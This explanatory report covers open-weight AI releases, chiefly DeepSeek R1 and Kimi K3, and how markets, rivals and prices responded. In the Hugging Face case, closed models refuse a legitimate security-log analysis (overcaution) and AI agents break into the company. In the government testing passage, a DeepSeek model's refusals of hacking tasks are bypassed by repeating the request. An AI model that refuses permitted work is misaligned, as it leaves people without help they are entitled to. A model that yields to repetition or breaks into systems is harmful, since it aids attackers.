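# Open-weight AI releases and how rivals and governments respond to them

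## Open weights, closed models and the releases that drew a response

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have published such models since 2023, and the best are now only months behind the strongest models whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, drew far more attention than the rest. Both came from Chinese companies. Around the time of both releases, share prices fell, rival companies brought out models of their own, and governments argued over whether such releases should continue. It is hard to tell how much of this the releases caused.

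### What a download permits

A language model predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. A program turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using the model's weights. Training adjusts those weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions are good. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, which are saved as large but ordinary computer files. The program that does the arithmetic is comparatively short, and developers of open-weight models usually publish it too, so anyone with the weight files has a complete copy of the model.

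A company that keeps a model's weights to itself has a closed model. Customers reach it through a chat page or an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests to the company's servers. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. The company can screen requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Governments can also interfere. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that US officials briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

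Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it without anyone's permission. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models. Staff wanted a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but closed models' safety filters blocked the job because the log was full of real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware, and no sensitive data left the company.

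Downloaders can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that the leading US open-weight model of November 2025, released by Deep Cogito, was a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model. Anyone with the weights can also host the model on their own servers and sell access to it, in competition with the developer.

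Not everyone can run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes even in a compact format of half a byte each. That is more than any single AI chip holds in its memory, so running the model takes a cluster of expensive chips and people who know how to operate it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks that only a small share of the organisations that buy AI services could turn published weights into a working service. Most users therefore use open-weight models through somebody else's server.

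*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why releasing a model's weights is permanent. Monitoring, filtering and banning users all depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. After a release, people can keep copies on private machines, where nobody else can see how they are used, and pass them on. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the released weights, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. When a DeepSeek model refused some of their hacking tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply without reversing the training, by repeating the request a few times. A developer who discovers a danger later can publish a safer model but cannot recall the old one. But honest users value this permanence, because nobody can alter or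 retire a model they have built something on.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and officials often call all of these models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, so that others can rebuild them or study how they were made. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, qualifies. Nvidia's Nemotron models come with much of their training data but not all, which places them between open source and open weights. Few prominent releases disclose as much as OLMo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found none with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter a model but cannot reproduce it or check what went into it.

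Open-weight releases also differ in their licences. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence. The research organisation Epoch AI sorts open-weight models into "unrestricted" and "restricted use", and earlier Kimi models appear in both groups.

### Distillation

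A rival can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the questions and answers. This is routine engineering when the teacher is open-weight, but with a closed teacher the developer has to go through the API. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models this way, through some 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3.

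The dispute matters because, if distillation works well, competitors can use a closed developer's own product to reduce its lead, and the next open-weight model will be partly a copy of the leading closed models. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that it works well on long tasks. Suppose that at each step the student has a small probability ε of departing from what the teacher would have done. Over T steps, the probability of at least one departure is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, or roughly εT while that product is small. At ε = 0.1%, a task of 100 steps goes off course about 10% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps about 63%. The student is poorly prepared to recover, because it has trained only on situations that the teacher reached, and its own mistakes lead to different ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, teaches recovery. Closed developers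 also hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

Neither point is conclusive, since a student model may still do well on benchmarks made of short questions. But Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company with good reason to blame copying, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

### The releases

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first model in this sequence, only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. Meta published the weights of its later models deliberately. The dates below come mainly from Lambert and, for the two newest models, from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

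| Weights public | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | A leak |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | Largest version has 405 billion weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Reasoning model under the MIT licence |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (China) | Can run on Huawei-made processors |
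| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Top-scoring open-weight model until K3 |
| 27 July 2026 (date set by Moonshot) | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Announced on 16 July |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Top-scoring open-weight model on 3 December |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | Top-scoring American open-weight model on 3 December |

Moonshot made K3 available through its own service on 16 July, when it had promised the weights but not yet released them. Investors and officials reacted at once, without waiting for the weights. Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that the company later published them on Hugging Face.

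R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the computing needed to run the model, but all 671 billion weights still have to fit in memory. R1 was a reasoning model, which wrote out intermediate steps before answering and, unusually for the time, showed them to the user. On tests of mathematics and science it scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, then the leading closed reasoning model, at a far lower API price.

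DeepSeek's reported training costs attracted as much notice as the scores. The company put the computing cost of the base model at $5.576 million, and a later account put the reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. Stanford's AI Index estimated about $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's base-model figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and outside analysts questioned the company's claims, so the real difference in cost was probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

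K3 is about four times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description published with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active (some news reports put the active count at about 50 billion). The model handles text, images and video and can take in a million tokens at once. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 57 on its general Intelligence Index, which placed it third, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced text at less than half the speed of those two leaders, and Moonshot charged close to frontier prices for it. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

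R1 and K3 came close to the frontier by different routes. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes R1 to a laboratory that was very quick to take up reasoning models, and K3 to steady work on data, architecture and scale. A fast follower can catch up soon after a new technique appears, because the leaders have had little time to build on it. K3 did not have that advantage, so it seems to be better evidence that an open-weight developer can stay close to the frontier.

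### How far behind?

Researchers usually express the capability gap in time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a closed model with a score at least as high first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over several years. By this measure, the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, R1 130, K3 95, K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. The count for R1 starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

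The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. On 3 December 2026 it was 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

In a narrower comparison, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. On one of these, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker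 evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulations also lacked active defenders. AISI ran these tests before K3's weights were available. In December, it reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June on three new networks and that the gap had broadly held.

Other estimates of the lag run from about three months to ten, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index at six to seven months in October. A single model can also do well on one test and poorly on another. K3 ranked third in the world on a general index, but in a test by the US standards agency NIST, it failed in all 41 attempts to write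 an exploit that takes full control of a target, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. It attributes the difference to developers of open-weight models letting test questions into their training data or tuning their models to the tests. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. The analysis also predates K3.

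All these figures compare today's open-weight models with the older closed models they have matched. People worried about misuse or planning a business would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, which nobody can measure yet. Closed laboratories also have models they have not released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger than any public comparison can show. A reasonable reading of the public record puts open-weight models three to four months behind closed ones in general ability at the end of 2026, and four to seven months behind in hacking.

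### Sequence and cause

An event that follows a release is not necessarily a response to it. In both main cases, companies were reporting their earnings around the time of the release, and K3's announcement also came during a slide in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the price movements as descriptive evidence and does not try to isolate the releases' share of them. Rivals' behaviour is no easier to interpret, because a large model takes months to prepare. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 appeared, so the later launch of either model does not by itself show a reaction. Companies may also act alike because they face the same pressures. Hugging Face traces much of the growth in Chinese open releases during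 2025 to R1, but it also observes that these companies faced similar limits on computing power, cost and regulation, which might have pushed several of them toward openness anyway. Stronger evidence of cause would include a decision-maker's own explanation from the time, or a difference in behaviour between firms that the release threatened and similar firms that it did not.

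## What investors inferred from two releases

Share prices are the quickest record of how people responded to a release. They depend on the profits investors expect companies to make, so the pattern of gains and losses after a piece of news offers clues to what investors think it means. Taboga used this approach to compare the releases of R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. Broad American share indices fell by almost the same amount around both releases, but the heaviest losers were chipmakers in the first case and other Chinese AI laboratories in the second.

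### The two sell-offs

Taboga measured each price change from the market close on the first day of an event window to the close on the last. The R1 window runs from Friday 24 January to Monday 27 January 2025, so it covers one day of trading. The K3 window runs from Wednesday 15 July to Friday 17 July 2026 and covers two. Taboga based the windows on press accounts of when prices moved and concedes that their exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

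| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

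Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. The fall in its share price on 27 January erased $593 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Two other chip companies, Marvell and Broadcom, fell 19.1% and 17.4%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI at more than $1 trillion.

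### Reading the pattern

Investors had valued chipmakers on the assumption that frontier AI would need ever more computing. DeepSeek then said it had trained a frontier model on a small budget. If other laboratories could do the same, they would buy fewer chips than analysts had forecast, and chipmakers' shares would be worth less. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Fortune (2025) that R1 could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". Companies that buy a lot of computing had less to fear from a drop in the amount AI needs, which would explain why Meta's shares rose that day and Amazon's barely moved.

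K3 gave investors less reason to revise their estimates of computing needs, because Moonshot made no comparable claim about training costs and charged close to frontier prices. In Taboga's reading, investors learned that there was one more credible supplier of near-frontier models, which is worst for companies selling similar models. K3 outscored Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the top-scoring open-weight model, and it accepted images and video directly, which only MiniMax's M3 had done among open models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and none of their shares fell more than 1.3%.

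The evidence for this second reading is weaker. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can say whether they would have fallen as much after R1. Taboga's percentages are also unadjusted, and shares in a young company with one main product tend to fall further than a conglomerate's on any bad day. Gordon names Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's backers, so investors may have expected gains on those stakes to offset any harm from the new competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public shares at the time, so Taboga could use only futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. These fell 1.8% and 5.0% respectively, but trading in them may have been too thin for the falls to mean much. The contrast between Nvidia's two losses is more reliable because it compares the same share in both windows.

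Chip shares did fall in July, though, and some commentators had an explanation that does not depend on cheap training. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* describes a fear that if capable models become cheap or free, the largest technology companies might never recoup the roughly $700 billion they were spending on AI in 2026. AI companies would then have less money for chips, however much computing their models needed, so K3 could have worried chip investors too.

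### Other news on the same days

Taboga does not estimate what either release caused, because both windows included earnings reports and the second also included the slide in chip shares and the war with Iran. The releases' effects could even have been larger than the declines, since good news may have raised prices at the same time. For example, shares of Goldman Sachs and BlackRock had jumped on strong profits earlier in the week of K3's announcement (Choe, 2026, *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*).

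Markets had a lot of bad news in July. Choe described weeks of pressure on chip shares and a rise in Brent crude oil from about $76 to almost $87 a barrel within a week. Towfighi and Isidore, in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China's latest AI breakthrough*, reported that a leading chip index closed on Friday 20% below its late-June record, after falling only 1.6% that day. If this is the index in Taboga's table, it lost more than 4% on Thursday. Alphabet fell 4% on Thursday after reports that it was delaying a major AI model, and another 2% on Friday, so most of its loss in the table can be explained without Moonshot. Sameer Samana, a strategist at Wells Fargo, told Towfighi and Isidore that markets "were just looking for any excuse to sell".

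The January 2025 crash has fewer rival explanations, but its timing is stranger. DeepSeek published the training cost of its base model on 27 December and released R1 on 20 January, yet the crash came on 27 January. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses and adoption figures to circulate. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, adds that American Google searches for DeepSeek kept climbing until 28 January, and that its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January. Since the central facts were already public, investors may have been reacting partly to other people's sudden interest in them.

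To help isolate R1's effect, Zhao also calculated abnormal returns. An abnormal return is a share's actual return minus the return expected from its usual relationship to the whole market, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap in returns between cheap and expensive shares. Zhao added these up over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025. Companies that develop generative AI or supply its hardware had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Among other American companies, those that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 did 1.2% better than those that had not. The advantage was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, which have the most to gain from a cheap model they can run privately.

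This supports the view that investors saw R1 as shifting profits from AI's suppliers to its users. Zhao found no such pattern in the days before the release, or when sorting companies by how much they had talked about tariffs. The method controls for general market movements but not for other AI news from the same six days.

Neither episode is typical. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 release dates for major models, including the open-weight Llama 3 and R1. In the days around a release, companies whose shares had recently moved closely with AI use did better on average than companies whose shares had not. People remember R1 and K3 because prices fell, so they cannot show how investors usually respond to an open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4 caused less of a shock in April 2026, according to Gordon, although it too came close to the frontier at a very low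 price.

### Spending on chips after R1

Nvidia's revenue has grown since January 2025, contrary to investors' fear at the time that AI companies would need fewer chips. Taboga notes that it was $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months a year later. Nvidia has since reported $115.8 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

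Its largest customers also increased their budgets. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital assets such as buildings and servers in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, the last year before R1.

K3 had no visible effect on these plans either. The four companies' combined forecast for 2026 was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its own figure by $5 billion in October, but it attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

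These figures show that chip purchases did not fall. They don't show what the companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never published R1, and the total might have been higher. They also don't show that the spending will pay off. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the previous year.

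Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to demand for its chips. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the shares lost about 40% in a month, even though revenue was double that of a year before. Investors were again doubting that AI spending would pay off, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned, and US regulators had begun examining the company's accounts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, but it is a reason for some caution about the revenue figures. Customers' own reports also show rising spending, which is consistent with Nvidia's sales.

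### Does cheaper AI mean more chips?

On the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket", the opposite of what investors feared (quoted in Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, 2025). The argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for many more purposes. Microsoft rents out computing for AI, so Nadella had a financial interest in the argument.

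Whether it holds depends on how strongly customers respond to price, as the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a task takes c units of computing, its price is proportional to c, and the elasticity is a constant η. Customers then buy a number of tasks proportional to c^(−η), so the total computing they use is proportional to c × c^(−η), or c^(1−η).

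Suppose engineers cut c, the computing needed for each task, to a tenth of its old level. If the elasticity is 0.5, total computing falls to about a third of its old level. At 1 it stays the same, because customers buy ten times as many tasks. At 1.1 it rises by about 26%, and at 2 it rises tenfold. Use could therefore soar, as Nadella predicted, while chip sales fell, if use grew less than tenfold.

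Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated this elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using records of paid model use on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above 1, and they conclude that the Jevons effect has limited scope. Short-run estimates miss products that companies build only after prices have been low for a while, so the long-run response could be larger.

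Taboga, by contrast, calls what happened after R1 the Jevons paradox in practice. Total use on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the leading American laboratories' closed models grew nearly fortyfold, even as their share of the total shrank. But lower prices can explain only part of the total growth. With a price elasticity of 1.1, prices would have had to fall about seventyfold to produce it, and the list prices of leading models fell far less.

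Taboga also cites reasoning models and agents as a cause of the growth, because they work through long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots did. Models also became useful for more kinds of work, and some of OpenRouter's growth may reflect developers moving to it from elsewhere. The prediction that cheap models would shrink the market for chips has failed so far, but no one has shown that R1's low cost made the market grow.

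A shortage of computing also delays any fall in chip purchases. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company that learns to serve each request with less computing can use the freed chips to serve more of them. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it did not have enough computing to serve them.

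## How downloadable weights push down closed models' prices

Predictions about chip demand after R1 were based on the assumption that AI would become cheaper. An open-weight release can lower prices because many companies can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. That cheap alternative limits what a developer can charge for a closed model of similar quality. Data on hosting prices support the first part of this argument fairly well. The effect on closed models is harder to show, because their developers also compete with one another and keep finding cheaper ways to run their models.

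### From hardware rent to a price ceiling

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found five services offering Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. When OpenAI cut two prices in July 2026, Amazon's cloud matched both cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). By contrast, sixteen companies were competing to sell DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The hosts other than DeepSeek had paid nothing to train it.

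A host's main cost is computing. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a host rents a server with eight AI chips for $24 an hour, and that the server can generate 5,000 tokens a second for all its customers together. That makes 18 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $24 ÷ 18, or $1.33 per million. Demand varies over the day, so some capacity goes unused. If customers use half of it, each token sold costs twice as much, or $2.67 per million. In general,

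cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × R ÷ (3,600 × s × u),

where R is the hourly rent, s is the number of tokens per second at full load, and u is the share of capacity that customers use. For simplicity, this charges the whole rent to output tokens, although hosts also charge for reading input.

A host that charges $10 per million tokens will lose customers to one that rents the same server and charges $5. Hosts can profitably undercut each other until the price nears their cost of about $2.67 plus the profit they need to stay in business. A host with better software can charge less, because at 10,000 tokens a second and the same use of capacity, its cost is $1.33.

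Customers choosing between an open and a closed model care about the cost of a finished task. Suppose a task takes n₁ million tokens on the open model, at a price of p₁ per million, and n₂ million on the closed one. Suppose also that the customer would pay up to V extra per task for the closed service, perhaps because it is faster or more reliable. The most the closed developer can charge per million tokens without losing this customer is

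(p₁n₁ + V) ÷ n₂.

If each model needs a million tokens per task and the customer places no extra value on the closed service (V is zero), the ceiling on the closed model's price is the open model's price, $2.67. If the open model needs two million tokens while the closed model still needs one million, the ceiling rises to $5.33. If the customer also values the closed service at an extra $3 per task, it rises to $8.33. A closed developer can therefore keep its price up by making its model use fewer tokens or by offering something the open model's hosts do not.

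Hosting prices partly fit this account. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models, weighted by use. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

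But competition doesn't always bring prices down to cost. Most of the open-weight models in Demirer and colleagues' data had only one host. When a model had several, they often charged very different prices for it, and faster hosts charged more. DeepSeek kept a gross margin of 82.9% on its API business, according to figures that Nolan reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), which means that serving customers cost about 17 cents of each dollar they paid. DeepSeek may run its models far more cheaply than other hosts can, or those hosts may not be putting much pressure on its prices.

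A licence can also raise the price. Nolan reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3. A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge 43% more to break even, which would raise the $2.67 in the example to $3.81.

### Prices per token and per task

The prices below, which Taboga collected, are in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

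| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Around R1's release** | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | $0.55 | $2.19 | – |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | – |
| **Around K3's release** | | | |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
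| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1-preview's output as DeepSeek did for R1's. K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% of Claude Fable 5's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29.2% less than on Sol. K3 is wordy, generating about 130 million output tokens across the tests, while the median for other models was about 63 million. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of K3's $2,437 bill. K3 also scored lower than Sol, so the gap in cost per correct answer was probably even smaller.

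A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 used about half as many tokens as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of these tests, but it cost $1,498 to run, compared with $1,201 for Gemini.

Based on these figures, K3 seems to have put less pressure on closed models' prices than its list price would suggest. GLM-5.2 completed the tests for about a fifth of Sol's cost, so it set a much lower limit on closed models' prices for any task it could do well enough.

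### What rivals did to their prices

In early February 2025, Mercer, Spillard and Martin noted in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days, but they did not say for which products. They described OpenAI's launch of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January as a response to R1.

Announced price cuts are a poor guide to how closed models' prices change. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers usually keep a model's launch price for as long as they sell it, then release a better model at a similar price. The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023) fell about a thousandfold in two years. Prices were already falling steeply in 2023, well before R1's release.

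About a week after K3's announcement on 16 July 2026, Google introduced two cheaper models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5 within weeks of the announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the model as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price, but it cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Anthropic gave customers a better model for the same $25 per million output tokens, without cutting any list price.

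On 30 July, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12. It left the price of Sol, its strongest model, unchanged and added a faster version at twice the price. These figures come from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token.

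Other companies followed in August. xAI cut the price of some Grok models and Meta released a low-cost closed model, according to the AFP report *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (B360, 2026). Anthropic kept its top prices when it released Fable 5.1 in September, but it cut by 75% the charge for reusing text the model had already processed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This discount matters most for agents, which repeatedly send a model the same instructions and documents.

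DeepSeek said in August that it planned a "significant increase" in its prices for programmers. Users of its open-weight models could avoid the increase by switching to another host or running a model themselves. AFP described a bar in Beijing that ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash on two workstations and offered it free to customers.

### Did open weights cause the cuts?

OpenAI was considering lower prices five weeks before K3's announcement, so K3 cannot explain those discussions. On 11 June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was weighing large cuts because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Both companies were preparing to go public.

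Open-weight models might push down closed models' prices. In June, Semafor's *AI price war begins* described customers who saved up to 95% by using expensive models only for complex work and sending the rest to cheaper open-source ones. OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that some companies had bought software that switches between models automatically, which put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices.

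OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that rewriting the low-level code that runs on its chips reduced serving costs by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments to improve its "draft" model, a small model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. The improvements raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. If the two gains multiply, they reduce cost by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). The Information's late-June headline, *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026), suggests a larger saving. Even if that saving was separate, the total reduction would be about 65%, less than the 80% cut to Luna's price.

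OpenAI also mentioned savings from spreading requests better across its servers but gave no figure, so Luna's costs may have fallen by 80% after all. If they didn't, the company accepted a lower margin. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that heavy use could pay for training without very high margins, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Efficiency would explain how OpenAI could afford the cuts, but not fully why it passed the savings on to customers. Even a company without competitors may lower its price when its costs fall, though, because cheaper tokens attract more use.

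The sizes of the three price changes fit the idea of a price ceiling quite well. OpenAI rated Terra level with its older GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis had put K3 at about that level too. Terra's output price fell from $15 per million tokens, the same as K3's, to $12. Luna's new price was close to that of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at $0.87. Sol, which still outscored every open-weight model, did not get cheaper. But the pattern would look much the same if OpenAI had made its largest savings on Luna, or if demand for cheap models responds most strongly to price.

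The timing of the price cuts is weak evidence that K3 itself had an effect. OpenAI made them only three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, much sooner than usual, as Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were already on sale when OpenAI set the original prices, so their existence alone doesn't explain the quick change. K3 arrived during those three weeks, but so did Opus 5, Google's new models and at least some of OpenAI's efficiency gains. Cheap open-weight models as a group probably contributed to the cuts, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether K3 affected their timing or the price of Terra.

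### Why customers keep paying for closed models

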